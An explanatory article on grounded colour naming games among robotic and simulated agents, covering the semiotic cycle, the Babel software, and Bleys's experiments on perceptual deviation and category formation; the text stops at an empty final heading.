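# Grounded colour naming games as a method for studying emergent communication

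## What a colour naming game is and why colour is used

A grounded colour naming game is an experiment on how a shared vocabulary can arise among artificial agents that begin with no words and no colour categories. Two agents at a time, in robot bodies or in a simulation, face the same few coloured objects. One says a word for the colour of one object, and the other tries to point to that object. Researchers repeat this hundreds or thousands of times across a population and record which words and categories the agents develop. "Grounded" means that the agents connect their words to the world through their own sensors and actions, without definitions from a programmer.

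*A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes a colour naming game between two small humanoid Nao robots with toy monsters of different colours in front of them. The speaker has to refer to the green monster but has no category or word for green. It stores the colour its camera recorded as the starting point of a new category, invents the word "fusemo" and says it. The hearer doesn't know the word and cannot act on it, so the speaker points to the green monster. The hearer then stores the colour recorded by its own camera as a new category and attaches "fusemo" to it. This game has failed, but the next time one robot says "fusemo" with a green monster in view, the other can compare the colours it sees with the one it stored.

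The robots exchanged only a sound and a gesture, not their categories. In the example, the speaker's category starts from the colour value (7, 246, 9) and the hearer's from (5, 243, 2), and neither robot can look up the other's numbers. The same is true of every other agent in the population. There can be many more agents than robot bodies, because the software loads two agents into the robots for each game. How can agents with private perception, no access to one another's internal states and nobody in charge come to share words and categories?

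Nevens and colleagues reject the option of having robots in a real room send each other camera readings instead of words. Two cameras record an object from different angles and in slightly different light, and the robots may differ in build, so the number one robot sends will never quite match anything the other has measured. Calibrating all the cameras to one standard would reduce the mismatch, but somebody would have to do it, which would bring back the central control that the experiment is meant to do without. A category solves this problem because it covers a whole region of colours, so both robots' measurements can fall inside it.

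Some of the interest in the question comes from engineering. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) want to design robots that can talk to one another about surroundings their makers did not foresee, such as a distant planet, where a fixed list of categories might be useless. The question also interests linguists and cognitive scientists because people, like robots, have no access to one another's minds and yet share colour words. Steels and Belpaeme take no position on how people acquire colour categories, and offer their models as a way to find out what each theory would require.

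### Contexts, topics and success

An exchange like the one with the monsters is a language game, a scripted interaction, usually between two agents, with a task that communication helps to solve. The term comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who stressed that words get their meaning from their use in particular situations. One agent is the speaker and the other is the hearer, and the roles change from game to game. The objects present make up the context, and the topic is the object that the speaker wants the hearer to pick out. At the start, only the speaker knows the topic.

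The context determines how precise a word has to be. Steels and Belpaeme give the example of edible and poisonous mushrooms that differ only in colour. If the edible ones are orange and the poisonous ones white, a coarse distinction is enough to tell them apart. If both kinds are orange and only the shade differs, the mushroom eaters need finer categories and probably more words. An experimenter can therefore make the task harder without changing the agents, by adding more objects to the context or using objects with more similar colours.

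The standard measure of a population's performance is communicative success, the share of recent games in which the hearer picked the speaker's topic. It runs from 0 to 1. Nevens and colleagues average over the last 50 games, while Bleys (2015), in *Language strategies for the domain of colour*, uses the last 250. One failed game lowers the score by 0.02 with the 50-game window and by 0.004 with the 250-game window, so the shorter window gives a noisier curve that shows changes sooner.

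Nevens and colleagues plot a run in which five agents talk about six monsters, three of which appear in each game. Success rises from 0 to 1 over 250 games, or about 100 games per agent, since each game involves two agents. The curve starts at zero, rather than at the one-third success rate of random guessing among three monsters, because a hearer that does not know the word makes no guess.

### Naming an object and naming its colour

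The most widely studied language game, the naming game, is simpler than the colour naming game. Its agents agree on names for individual objects, building up a vocabulary of proper nouns. In simulations, each agent usually starts with an entry for every object and lacks only a label that the others also use. Robots have a harder task because they must also recognise an object as the same individual when they encounter it again. *The grounded naming game*, a chapter whose abstract reserves the term "proper name" for a specific recognisable individual, reports that a population can still build such a vocabulary from scratch.

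The colour word "fusemo", by contrast, has to apply to the green monster, to a green brick and to green things that no agent has yet seen. As Steels and Belpaeme put it, words name categories and not individual objects. In the colour naming game nobody supplies the categories, so the agents have to form them while agreeing on names for them.

That creates what Steels and Belpaeme call a chicken-and-egg problem. It seems that a group must share a category before naming it, but in that case naming could not help shape the category. They propose letting influence run both ways. A failed game can change the hearer's category as well as its vocabulary, and the changed category affects how the hearer uses words in later games.

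It also means that agents can agree on a word and still disagree about its meaning. Suppose two agents both use "fusemo" for green, but only one of them extends it to turquoise. Every game between them succeeds as long as the context contains a leaf-green object, a red one and a yellow one. The difference shows only when a turquoise object appears. Because this mismatch can't occur in a naming game with ready-made objects but can occur with colour, experiments on colour need to track the categories separately from the words.

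### Why colour

Colour is continuous: there are many intermediate shades between a clear green and a clear blue, and no boundary in the light itself separates the two. Human languages divide colours differently. Bleys gives some examples: Russian has two basic terms, *sinij* and *goluboj*, where English has "blue"; Japanese *ao* covers both green and blue; and Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has only five basic colour terms, one of which covers most of green and blue. A population of agents could also divide the space in many workable ways, so if its members end up with the same division, that agreement needs an explanation.

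Colour also has practical advantages. Steels and Belpaeme point out that data on colour are much easier to gather than data on smell or taste, that the physics is well understood, and that digital cameras are good. The vision problem is also small, because a robot only has to separate an object from its background and average the colour of its pixels, which yields three numbers. Experimenters can then compare two agents' categories by measuring how far apart the categories lie, which is much harder for a category like "chair".

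For distances to mean anything, the numbers must come from a suitable space. Many of these experiments use CIE L\*a\*b\*, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced in 1976. Its L\* axis gives lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a\* axis runs from green to red and the b\* axis from blue to yellow. The space is laid out so that the ordinary straight-line distance between two colours approximates how different they look to a person:

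distance = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

One of the robots in Bleys's experiments, for example, recorded a blue object at (35.5, 7.7, −40.7) and a blue-green one at (51.2, −17.1, −14.0). These differ by 15.7, 24.8 and 26.7 along the three axes, which gives a distance of about 40. In one series of simulations, Bleys required the colours in a context to be at least a set distance apart and varied that minimum from 40 to 60, so this pair would have been about as close as any he allowed. The colour space is based on measurements of human observers, so an agent that uses it starts with something like a human sense of which colours are similar, even though it has no categories yet.

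Simulations also need a set of colours to show the agents, and researchers borrowed Munsell chips from anthropology for this purpose. These are standard colour samples from a system that Albert H. Munsell devised in the early twentieth century, which classifies colours by hue, lightness ("value") and purity ("chroma"). Steels and Belpaeme used 1,269 matt chips. They took spectrometer readings of the light each chip reflects, at every nanometre from 380 to 800, and converted them to L\*a\*b\* values. The agents received these values as input and did not view the chips directly.

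Anthropologists have shown colour chips from the same system to people all over the world. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a comparison of 20 languages and argued that the best examples of colour words fall in similar places across cultures. Critics objected, among other things, that they had questioned very few speakers. The World Color Survey, a much larger follow-up, collected colour naming data for 110 languages of pre-industrial societies. Modellers rarely have such a large body of human results to compare with the categories of artificial agents. Researchers have continued to dispute what those results mean, and Steels and Belpaeme call colour categorisation one of the most controversial areas of cognitive science.

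A human informant who hears a colour word and points to the best chip for it is in the same position as the hearer in a language game. Steels and Belpaeme consider the two procedures equivalent except in their context, because the informant usually sees the whole array of chips at once, while an artificial agent sees a handful of objects. They think the array is the odder situation, and would like anthropologists to ask people about colours in more lifelike settings.

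Colour also has a drawback as these games use it, because an agent may utter only a single colour term and people seldom talk that way. Bleys cites a study in which British and Chinese participants could describe colour samples however they liked. The British used a single basic term such as "red" for about 16 per cent of the samples, and the Chinese for about 11 per cent. Participants mostly used longer descriptions, such as "dark red", or named a colour after a thing, as in "blood red". The colour naming game therefore models one small part of how people talk about colour, though most research on human colour categories has concentrated on that part.

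### From spatial words to an open toolkit

The method goes back to Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whose early experiments did not involve colour. In *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995), Steels placed simulated agents on a grid and had them refer to one another by name or by position. The agents started with six spatial relations, including "front", "behind" and "left", but no words. In a group of five, the agents hardly agreed on any words after 200 conversations. After 300 more, all five used the same name for one agent, and other words were spreading. Communicative success was already part of the mechanism. Each agent tracked how well a word had worked in its last few conversations, and the less well it had worked, the more likely the agent was to change it.

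Two years later Steels and Vogt, in *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, moved the games onto physical robots. The robots were Lego vehicles about 30 centimetres long, without cameras, which detected light and infrared and could talk about obstacles, a charging station or each other. They had to build their own distinctions by splitting the range of each sensor into regions, so meanings as well as words now emerged during play. The speaker still turned towards the topic before it spoke, so the hearer only had to check whether the word fitted and never had to identify the topic from the word alone. In the later colour games pointing comes after the word, so a success shows that the word helped the hearer identify the topic.

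Colour entered these games with the Talking Heads experiment, which ran from 1999 to 2001. In *The Talking Heads experiment*, Steels presents it as the first large-scale experiment of its kind with embodied agents. Software agents took turns inhabiting pairs of steerable cameras pointed at coloured geometric figures on a whiteboard. The agents could pick out a figure by its colour or by other properties. According to Bleys, it soon became clear that colour was rich enough to study by itself.

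Steels and Belpaeme used the colour naming game in simulation, typically with ten agents, to compare populations whose categories came from evolution, individual learning or learning through language. Every agent in their models perceived a given colour chip in the same way. In *The grounded colour naming game*, Bleys, Loetzsch and colleagues (2009) dropped this simplification by putting the agents into humanoid robots, each of which saw the objects from its own position.

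These experiments take a lot of work to set up, because researchers have to build the vision, categories, language processing and robot control and make them work together. Babel, a software package for research on the origins of language, had existed since the 1990s and had run on several kinds of robot, but it had no standard way of connecting to them. Nevens and colleagues added one in 2019 and released it with the complete code of their colour naming game. The release includes a simulator, so people without a pair of Nao robots can also run the experiment.

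## The semiotic cycle, step by step

In a colour naming game, the speaker turns what its camera recorded into a category, and the category into a word. The hearer starts from the word and works back to an object. Researchers call this sequence the semiotic cycle ("semiotic" means "to do with signs"). Nevens and colleagues cite Steels's 2012 chapter *Grounding Language through Evolutionary Language Games* for the term. It is a cycle because it starts and ends in the scene in front of the agents. The speaker looks at the objects, the hearer points to one of them, and the speaker's reaction affects what both agents do in later games.

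The cycle has three levels. At the sensorimotor level, agents interact with the physical world by seeing, speaking, listening and pointing. At the conceptual level, the speaker works out which category picks out the topic, and the hearer works out which object a category picks out. At the language level, they connect categories with words. The speaker moves from the sensorimotor level through the conceptual level to the language level, and the hearer takes the same route in reverse.

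Agents interact only at the sensorimotor level, where they share the scene, the spoken word and the gestures. Steels made this a general condition of language games in 2003, writing that all interaction goes through the world.

### One game in eleven steps

Nevens and colleagues divide the cycle into eleven scripted steps, which the agents follow in every game. In the "fusemo" game with the green monster, the steps are as follows.

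1. The software picks two agents at random, makes one the speaker and the other the hearer, and loads each into a robot. Each agent brings its own categories and words, but at this point neither has any.
2. Both robots take a picture of the scene. Image software separates the objects from the background and works out the average colour of each. The resulting list is the agent's world model. The scene is shared, but the world models are private: the speaker's has (7, 246, 9) for the green monster and the hearer's has (5, 243, 2).
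3. The speaker chooses the green monster as the topic. The hearer doesn't know this.
4. The speaker looks for a category that singles out the topic. It has none, so it creates one with (7, 246, 9) as the prototype, the central colour value of the category. This category will remain private.
5. The speaker looks for a word for the category, finds none and makes up "fusemo". It stores the link between the two, also privately, with a starting score of 0.5.
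6. The speaker says "fusemo" through a speech synthesiser, and the hearer's speech recognition turns the sound back into text. Both agents now have the word, but only the speaker has a meaning for it.
7. The hearer looks for "fusemo" in its own vocabulary and doesn't find it.
8. A hearer that knew the word would now apply its own category to its own world model and settle on an object. This hearer has no category to apply.
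9. The hearer would normally point to the object it had settled on, which would make its private guess public. Here it has no guess.
10. The speaker nods if the hearer chose correctly and otherwise points to the topic. It points to the green monster, so the hearer now knows what the topic was.
11. Both agents adjust their private knowledge. The hearer looks for a category that singles out the green monster, finds none, creates one from its own reading of (5, 243, 2) and links it to "fusemo".

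An observer with access to both robots can calculate how far apart the two new prototypes are:

√[(7 − 5)² + (246 − 243)² + (9 − 2)²] = √62 ≈ 7.9

These numbers cannot be L\*a\*b\* values, because a green toy would have a negative second number. They look like RGB values on the usual 0 to 255 scale. On that scale, pure red (255, 0, 0) is about 349 away from the speaker's prototype, so a mismatch of 7.9 is harmless as long as the other monsters have clearly different colours.

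### Which category to use

Step 4 takes more work once the speaker has some categories. It first finds the category whose prototype is nearest to the colour of the topic. Then it checks whether any other object in the context is even nearer to that prototype. If none is, the category is discriminating, and the speaker can use it. With p for the nearest prototype, t for the topic and d for distance, the condition is:

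d(p, t) < d(p, o) for every other object o in the context

In this check, the speaker does the hearer's task itself. A hearer that knows the word picks the object nearest to the prototype of its own category, so the speaker applies the same rule to find which object it would pick if it heard the word. This doesn't guarantee success, because the hearer has a different prototype and different colour readings, but it rules out words that would lead even the speaker to the wrong object.

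A simulation log published by Nevens and colleagues shows how much prototypes can differ without making a game fail. The simulation had ten agents and ran for 1,000 games, and the log gives every hundredth game in full. In game 100, the context contained a yellow object, which was the topic, at (94.5, −16.2, 103.1) in L\*a\*b\* and a green one at (83.0, −137.6, 90.6). The speaker's nearest prototype was 17.7 from the yellow object and 105.2 from the green one, so the category was discriminating. The speaker had two words for it, "dufami" and "pupibe", and said "dufami", which had the higher score.

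The hearer also knew "dufami". Its prototype for the word was 34.3 from the yellow object and 88.2 from the green one, so it pointed to the yellow object, and the speaker nodded. The hearer's prototype was 17.1 from the speaker's. Both agents then moved their prototypes slightly towards the colour they had just seen and adjusted the scores of their words.

Discrimination fails when the context contains two similar colours. Suppose the speaker from the "fusemo" game still has only its green category, with the prototype (7, 246, 9). It now records the green monster as (10, 240, 14) and a darker green brick, the topic, as (20, 180, 40). The monster is 8.4 from the prototype and the brick is 74.1 from it, so a hearer would take "fusemo" to mean the monster.

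The speaker therefore creates a second category, with the brick's colour as the prototype. The new category will pass the test unless another object has exactly the same recorded colour, because its distance from the topic is zero. But it has no word yet, so the speaker has to invent one. The hearer can't know this word, and the game fails.

### Stricter and looser rules

Steels and Belpaeme describe another version of the colour naming game, in which the speaker classifies every object in the context and can name the topic only if its category is not the best category for any other object. Under this rule, the monster and the brick would both count as green, so the speaker could name neither, and the game would fail before the speaker said anything.

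Bleys leaves out the test, and his speaker always uses the category nearest to the topic. He does this so that agents can name the better of two greens, which the strict rule prevents. But they will also use the word for the worse green, and the hearer will point to the wrong object. Bleys gives this as the main reason some games failed even when all the agents had the same ready-made English or Spanish colour categories. Success fell as he put more colours into the context.

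For a speaker that has only the "fusemo" category, the three rules lead to these results:

| Topic | Nevens and colleagues | Steels and Belpaeme | Bleys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green monster | Speaker says "fusemo" | Game ends without a word | Speaker says "fusemo" |
| Darker green brick | Speaker creates a new category and a new word | Game ends without a word | Speaker says "fusemo", and a hearer with a similar category points to the monster |

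The choice of rule therefore affects how many categories and words a population needs. Under the rule of Nevens and colleagues, agents get a second green category as soon as a speaker has to name the brick beside the monster, whereas Bleys's rule gives the speaker no reason to create one in that situation.

Hearers are more lenient than speakers in all these versions because they choose the object that fits best, however badly. Bleys points out that a hearer given its word for yellow will choose an orange object if nothing yellower is present, even if it also has a category for orange. He cites earlier work in which a strict test for hearers made communication worse, especially when the agents' categories did not yet match.

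A recent model with neural networks replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. In this model, which Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, the speaker calculates how similar each word is to each object in the scene. The score of a word is its similarity to the topic minus its highest similarity to any other object:

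score(w) = sim(t, w) − max sim(o, w), taken over the other objects o

(During training, a smooth approximation replaces the maximum so the networks can learn from all the objects in the scene.) The speaker then draws a word at random, favouring words with higher scores.

A positive score means that the word fits the topic better than it fits any other object. Nevens and colleagues set the same condition for a category, but their speaker tests only the nearest category, while the neural speaker compares all its words. In a made-up example, the topic is turquoise and the other object is leaf-green. The word for green has a similarity of 0.6 to the topic and 0.9 to the other object, so its score is −0.3. The word for blue has similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, so its score is 0.4. The neural speaker will tend to call the topic blue, because that word is more helpful in this context. The speaker in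 Nevens and colleagues' method finds that its nearest category, green, fails the test, and creates a new category.

The neural agents also have no separate step for choosing a category. They compare words with objects directly, so the conceptual level and the language level merge. The agents exchange as little information as in the robot game. Toquebiau and colleagues let them share only the words and the feedback on whether the game succeeded, which includes the topic's identity after a failure.

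### The software at each level

Nevens and colleagues built their game with Babel, which has a module for each level of the cycle, plus one that runs the script and one that records the results. The project's page, Emergent Languages' *Babel*, describes it as open-source software written in Common Lisp. Researchers at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris and three Belgian universities develop it. Other tools cover less. NetLogo, a popular program for simulations with many agents, has nothing built in for perception, categories or language. MoLE, which comes from linguistics, handles the language level but does not connect to robots.

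At the sensorimotor level, the robot interface provides a small set of commands, such as "observe the world", "speak", "hear", "point" and "nod". Each type of robot needs its own code to carry out these commands, but the game's script doesn't depend on that code, so experimenters can use a different robot without changing the script.

Incremental Recruitment Language (IRL) handles the conceptual level, representing the meaning of an utterance as a small program that the speaker wants the hearer to run. For a colour word, the program has one main operation, "filter by closest colour", which connects a context, a category and a topic. Bleys explains that IRL can run such a program in different directions, depending on what the agent knows. The speaker knows the context and the topic, so IRL finds the category. The hearer knows the context and gets the category from the word, so IRL finds the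 topic. When a game fails, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer can then search for a category just as the speaker did.

This helps a hearer learn from an utterance it only partly understands. Bleys gives the example of "the wabado ball", spoken to a hearer that knows "the" and "ball" but not "wabado". Once the speaker points to the right ball, the hearer can run the known parts of the program and search for a category that singles it out from the other balls. That category is the hearer's best guess at the meaning of "wabado".

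Fluid Construction Grammar (FCG) handles the language level. Its basic unit is the construction, a pairing of a form with a meaning. The speaker's construction for "fusemo" pairs the word with the colour program, filled in with the speaker's green category. Agents use the same constructions to find the word for a meaning when speaking and the meaning of a word when listening. Constructions can also combine words. In Bleys's example of the French phrase *le ballon rouge* ("the red ball"), one construction contributes the ball, another contributes the colour, and a third makes sure that both apply to the same object.

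A game with single colour words needs very little of this. One operation and one construction are always enough. Steels and Belpaeme did the same job with a table of links between words and categories, where each link has a strength between 0 and 1. Nevens and colleagues say they use only the basic functions, for teaching purposes. IRL and FCG become useful when agents have to combine words, as in "dark blue", or develop a grammar.

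Van Eecke and Beuls (2025) made FCG available for Python, now the standard language in this kind of research, by releasing *PyFCG*. Each grammar in the library is private to one agent by design, so it starts out empty and cannot exist outside that agent. Van Eecke and Beuls demonstrate the library with a naming game for individual objects. When the hearer doesn't know a word, the program gives the hearer both the word and the topic. The topic is a ready-made label such as "obj-3", so both agents have exactly the same meaning for the word.

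PyFCG's *Walkthrough Tutorial* brings the naming game closer to perception by using 2,000 photographs of 40 people's faces as the world. Each agent first trains its own neural network to tell the people apart. The agents then have to agree on names, although one may put a person in class 7 and another may put the same person in class 34. This difference is partly artificial, because all the networks learn from the same 40 labels and the code then renumbers the classes for each agent. The colour game does not need this renumbering, because each agent creates its own categories as it plays.

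### How a failure at each step shows up

In the game of Toquebiau and colleagues, neural agents choose from a fixed set of words and the listener always picks the object it judges most similar to the word, so every failure is a wrong guess. The colour naming game of Nevens and colleagues can fail in more ways, but each failure scores zero on the measure of communicative success.

At the conceptual level, the speaker may have no category that distinguishes the topic from the other objects. It then creates a category and a word for it, and the hearer doesn't know the word. At the language level, the speaker may have a suitable category but no word for it, so it invents one that the hearer doesn't know either. If the hearer knows the word but links it to a category that fits another object better, it points to the wrong object. Only this last failure reveals a difference between the two agents'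 meanings. It cannot happen in the Python naming game, because the script counts a game as successful as soon as the hearer recognises the word.

Two of the eleven games in the published log failed, both because the hearer did not know the speaker's word. In game 1, neither agent had any categories. The speaker created one for a magenta object and called it "bipura", and the hearer then had to create a category as well. In game 500, the speaker called a red object "muzazu". The hearer already had a category for red, with a prototype only 0.7 away from the speaker's, but its word for red was "zuvoba". It added "muzazu" as a second word for the existing category.

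One game failed between two agents whose categories were 0.7 apart, while game 100 succeeded between two whose categories were 17.1 apart. A single result is therefore weak evidence of how well two agents' categories match. To find out why a game failed, an experimenter has to inspect the agents' categories and words, which Babel's monitoring module records along with the success rate.

Some failures are also unavoidable, because a hearer learns a new word only when a game fails. Nevens and colleagues' population of five agents ended up with six words. One agent invented each word and the other four had to learn it, so at least 24 games failed. The agents also invented words that later died out, which caused more failures. A low success rate early in a run is therefore partly a sign that the agents are learning.

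Mistakes at the sensorimotor level are harder to trace. If the image software merged two monsters into one object, the hearer's world model might not contain the topic. If the speech recognition turned "fusemo" into "fusimo", the hearer would learn a word that nobody had said. The simulation in the published log excludes such problems because the software passes words on without error and both agents receive the same colour values. After game 1, the speaker and the hearer therefore had identical prototypes for "bipura", (66.66, 104.42, −51.89).

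## Grounding in sensors, and what changes with real robots

If the two agents had each used their own camera, they would have ended that first game with different prototypes, because their readings of the magenta object would have differed. Bleys calls this difference between readings perceptual deviation and measures it as their distance in L\*a\*b\* space.

Experiments that go by the name "grounded" differ in how much of the real world they let in. The colours can be real measurements even if no agent has a camera, as with the spectrometer readings that Steels and Belpaeme gave their agents. A camera brings in noise and the lighting of a particular room. A body brings in a viewpoint, so two agents get different readings of one object. Live play also brings in whatever can go wrong between two robots during a game, such as a misheard word or a misread gesture. An experiment can have some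 of these ingredients without the others:

| Experiment | Measured colours | Camera | Own viewpoint | Live play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steels and Belpaeme, Munsell chips | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bleys, both agents get one robot's recording | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bleys, each agent gets its own robot's recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nevens and colleagues, two Nao robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

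Loetzsch and Spranger (2010) argue in *Why robots?* that using real robots leads to more realistic and robust models, that real perception can give words richer meanings, and that having a body can itself drive the evolution of language. The 2009 humanoid robot experiment allows a partial test of these claims because it separates the effect of the viewpoint from the effect of the objects the robots see.

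### Recording the scenes

Two Sony humanoid robots, each about 60 centimetres tall, stood in a closed office with two to four coloured objects in front of them. The objects came from a stock of 20, of which ten were boxes, buckets and foam bricks, and ten were cones, toy animals and a ball. Each robot used one of the cameras in its head, which delivered up to 30 small images (176 by 144 pixels) a second.

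The vision software Bleys describes was calibrated to recognise the background in these images, and it treated every region that differed from the background as a possible object. Objects that partly overlapped could come out as a single region, as a blue block and a green block do in one of his example images. The software therefore also compared the pixels with the colours of objects it had already identified, and followed each object from image to image with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements. It then averaged the colour of all the pixels belonging to an object and converted the result to L\*a\*b\*. It also calculated each object's position and size, but the agents could use only colour to choose and interpret their words.

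Michael Spranger and Martin Loetzsch had recorded the scenes beforehand, and the agents learned from these recordings instead of playing the games live on the robots. *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* (Loetzsch, 2014) probably describes the same collection. Between recordings, an experimenter added, removed, moved or turned an object, following instructions from a program that tracked how often each object had appeared. Once both robots saw the same set of objects, the software stored what each of them perceived. The collection has 532 scenes, of which 143 contain two objects, 268 three and 121 four. This gives 1,574 sightings of an object, each from two viewpoints.

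In an earlier experiment with 150 scenes, described in *Flexible Word Meaning in Embodied Agents*, Wellens, Loetzsch and Steels (2008) used recordings because thousands of live games would take too long and they wanted to be able to repeat and control their experiments. Recordings also saved time in the colour experiment, where ten agents played 10,000 two-player games each, or 50,000 in all, so each of the 532 scenes would come up about 94 times. Recordings also let researchers replay a scene with one thing changed, for example by giving both agents the same robot's view.

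For each game, the software chose a recorded scene at random and gave one robot's record to the speaker and the other's to the hearer. An agent pointed to an object by sending its coordinates to the other agent, which converted them to its own frame of reference and chose the nearest object. For this conversion, the robots worked out each other's position from boxes with barcode-like markers that both could see. The robots could also make 18 pointing movements with their arms, but Loetzsch used these only for demonstrations. Words and feedback passed directly between the agents.

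Loetzsch argues that these shortcuts do not make the study less realistic, because people also bring powerful abilities for sharing attention to a conversation. The argument seems reasonable if the question is how agents cope with different colour readings. But because of the shortcuts, the experiment provides no evidence about misheard words, and very little about misread gestures.

### One duck, two colours

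In one of the scenes that Bleys shows, the robots see a yellow toy duck from different sides and distances. The robot on the left records it as (50.5, 26.7, 39.6) and the robot on the right as (62.2, 27.9, 52.5). The perceptual deviation is

√[(62.2 − 50.5)² + (27.9 − 26.7)² + (52.5 − 39.6)²] = √304.7 ≈ 17.5

The duck looks lighter and yellower to the robot on the right, while the green–red values hardly differ. The duck's overall deviation is unusually large. The mean over all scenes is 6.7, with a standard deviation of 4.6, and the other two objects in the duck's scene deviate by only 1.8 and 4.3.

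Even a difference of 17.5 between the two robots' readings of the duck doesn't cause an error in this scene. Suppose the hearer is in the right-hand robot and its prototype for yellow is exactly the colour that the left-hand robot recorded for the duck. The hearer's own reading of the duck is 17.5 away from that prototype, but the next nearest object, a blue-green one, is about 69 away, so the hearer picks the duck.

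The result changes if the scene also contains an object of a similar colour, such as a brownish-orange block that both robots record as (50, 35, 40). The block is only 8.3 from the hearer's prototype, so the hearer now picks it instead of the duck. The speaker cannot foresee this. If it has the same prototype, its own reading of the duck matches perfectly, and its category passes the test of singling out the topic. Perceptual deviation can therefore make a game fail even when both agents have the same category and the speaker has checked that it singles out the topic.

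The learning rule limits how far any single odd view can move an agent's prototype. After a successful game, an agent moves its prototype 5 per cent of the way towards the colour it has just recorded. An agent whose prototype matched the left-hand robot's reading of the duck would shift it by less than one unit after seeing the duck from the right. Agents swap robots from game to game, so over time their prototypes settle among the colours recorded from different views.

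### Separating the viewpoint from the objects

Bleys ran the same experiments under three conditions. In the first, both agents received the same randomly chosen Munsell chips. He matched these artificial scenes to the robots' scenes in the number of objects per scene, the total number of colours, and the smallest and largest distances between colours in a scene. In the second, both agents received the same robot's recording. In the third, the most realistic, each agent received its own robot's recording.

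The two conditions with robot data differ only in whether the agents share a view, so comparing them isolates the effect of perceptual deviation. Comparing the chips with a single robot's recording is meant to show the effect of what Bleys calls structure, the uneven spread of colours in the robots' surroundings. When he sorted the recorded colours by the nearest English category, 28 per cent were red and 20 per cent green, but only 4 per cent were yellow, 4 per cent were orange, and none were pink, grey or white. This comparison isolates its effect less well than the first, because it also replaces spectrometer readings with camera readings, which vary from scene to scene even for the same object.

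Under each condition, Bleys carried out four experiments:

- **Baseline.** Two agents use fixed categories based on English colour terms. They succeed in roughly 80 per cent of games.
- **Acquisition.** A learner without any categories plays with a teacher who uses the English terms. After 2,000 games with the eight terms that occur in the robot data, the pair does almost as well as the baseline agents.
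- **Formation.** Ten agents start without categories or words. After 10,000 games each, they communicate more successfully than the agents in the baseline and acquisition experiments.
- **Adaptation.** Ten agents start with the English categories and can shift their prototypes, but they cannot add categories or words. They also do better than the baseline agents, under all three conditions.

In the baseline experiment, structure raised success and perceptual deviation lowered it slightly. Bleys attributes the high success in the formation experiment mainly to the number of categories. The agents formed about 20 categories with the robot data and about 25 with the chips, so they could tell apart objects that share an English colour term.

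Having more categories cannot fully explain the improvement, because the adaptation agents also improved, and their number of categories was fixed. They improved by moving their categories to suit the objects. In the baseline experiment, the two agents had identical categories throughout but still did worse than agents that could adjust theirs separately. This suggests that in a particular setting, suiting categories to the objects can help communication more than matching them perfectly between agents.

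### Measuring whether agents mean the same thing

To see how closely the agents' categories matched, Bleys used a measure called interpretation variance. For each word, it takes all the pairs of agents that know the word and averages the distance between their prototypes:

I(w) = 2 / [n(n − 1)] × the sum of d(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs of agents i and j

Here n is the number of agents that know the word w, and pᵢ is agent i's prototype for it. A value of zero means that they all have the same prototype.

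The score for the whole population is an average over the words, weighted by how likely each word is to turn up. Suppose that all four agents in a population know word A and two of them also know word B. The chance that the speaker knows B is one half, and a speaker that knows both words uses B half the time, so B turns up in a quarter of games and A in the other three quarters. If the prototypes for A are 8 apart on average and those for B are 20 apart, the interpretation variance is

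0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11

An older version of the measure weighted each word by the number of agents that knew it. It would give 12 in this example because it counts the rarer word more than its use justifies. Both versions assume that a speaker is equally likely to use any word it knows, which is only roughly true when some colours are more common than others.

In the formation experiment, interpretation variance was much lower with the robot data than with the chips, and slightly lower again when both agents shared one robot's view. The large difference arises because the robots' surroundings contained only 20 objects, whose colours form clusters. This leaves few useful positions for a colour category, so different agents end up with similar categories. The lower variance does not mean that the agents were better at learning from each other.

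Perceptual deviation did little harm by comparison. Agents with their own views are also unlikely ever to bring the variance down to zero, because each builds its prototypes from a different series of readings. Even in a simulation where the agents saw identical colours, a learner's prototypes stayed about 10 away from its teacher's. The learner's prototypes tended to move towards the centre of the colours that the teacher named with each of its own, and Bleys suggests that the teacher's prototypes did not lie exactly there.

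### How English the categories became

Bleys also tested whether the surroundings made the agents' categories more like those of English speakers. He used 86 colour chips that English-speaking participants had named consistently and that belonged to the eight categories in the robot data. He paired each of an agent's categories with the English category that gave the best overall match, and counted how many chips the agent then named as the participants had. To make the comparison fair, he limited the agents in the formation experiment to eight categories. Fixed English prototypes scored 80 out of 86, so even an agent that copied them exactly would have missed six chips.

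| Chips named as in English | Munsell chips | One robot's view | Own robot's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, all 86 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Formation, all 86 | 31.2 | 49.3 | 45.8 |
| Formation, 22 green chips | 3.0 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Formation, 25 blue chips | 6.2 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Formation, 14 purple chips | 6.7 | 10.5 | 7.7 |

Agents with an English-speaking teacher scored about the same under all three conditions. Agents that started from nothing, however, gained 18.1 correct chips when the colours came from a single robot's view instead of Munsell chips, and green accounted for 11.3 of them. Giving the agents separate views then lowered the score by 3.5 chips.

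Bleys attributes the gain to the objects, whose colours were better examples of the English categories than randomly chosen chips. The manufacturers of the toys and boxes presumably aimed for clear reds, greens and blues, so part of the resemblance to English was already present in the objects' colours before the agents formed any categories. Even so, under every condition the formation agents named fewer than half of the blue chips and almost none of the four brown chips as English speakers did.

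Bleys concludes that embodiment had a positive effect overall. The separate comparisons show that the benefit came from the objects, which the experimenters had chosen, and that having a body with its own viewpoint made communication slightly harder. Simulated agents could get the same benefit from an artificial set of colours with the same clusters. The learning methods still worked with real cameras, which supports Loetzsch and Spranger's claim about robustness, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that a body itself drives language evolution.

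### Why colour survives a change of viewpoint

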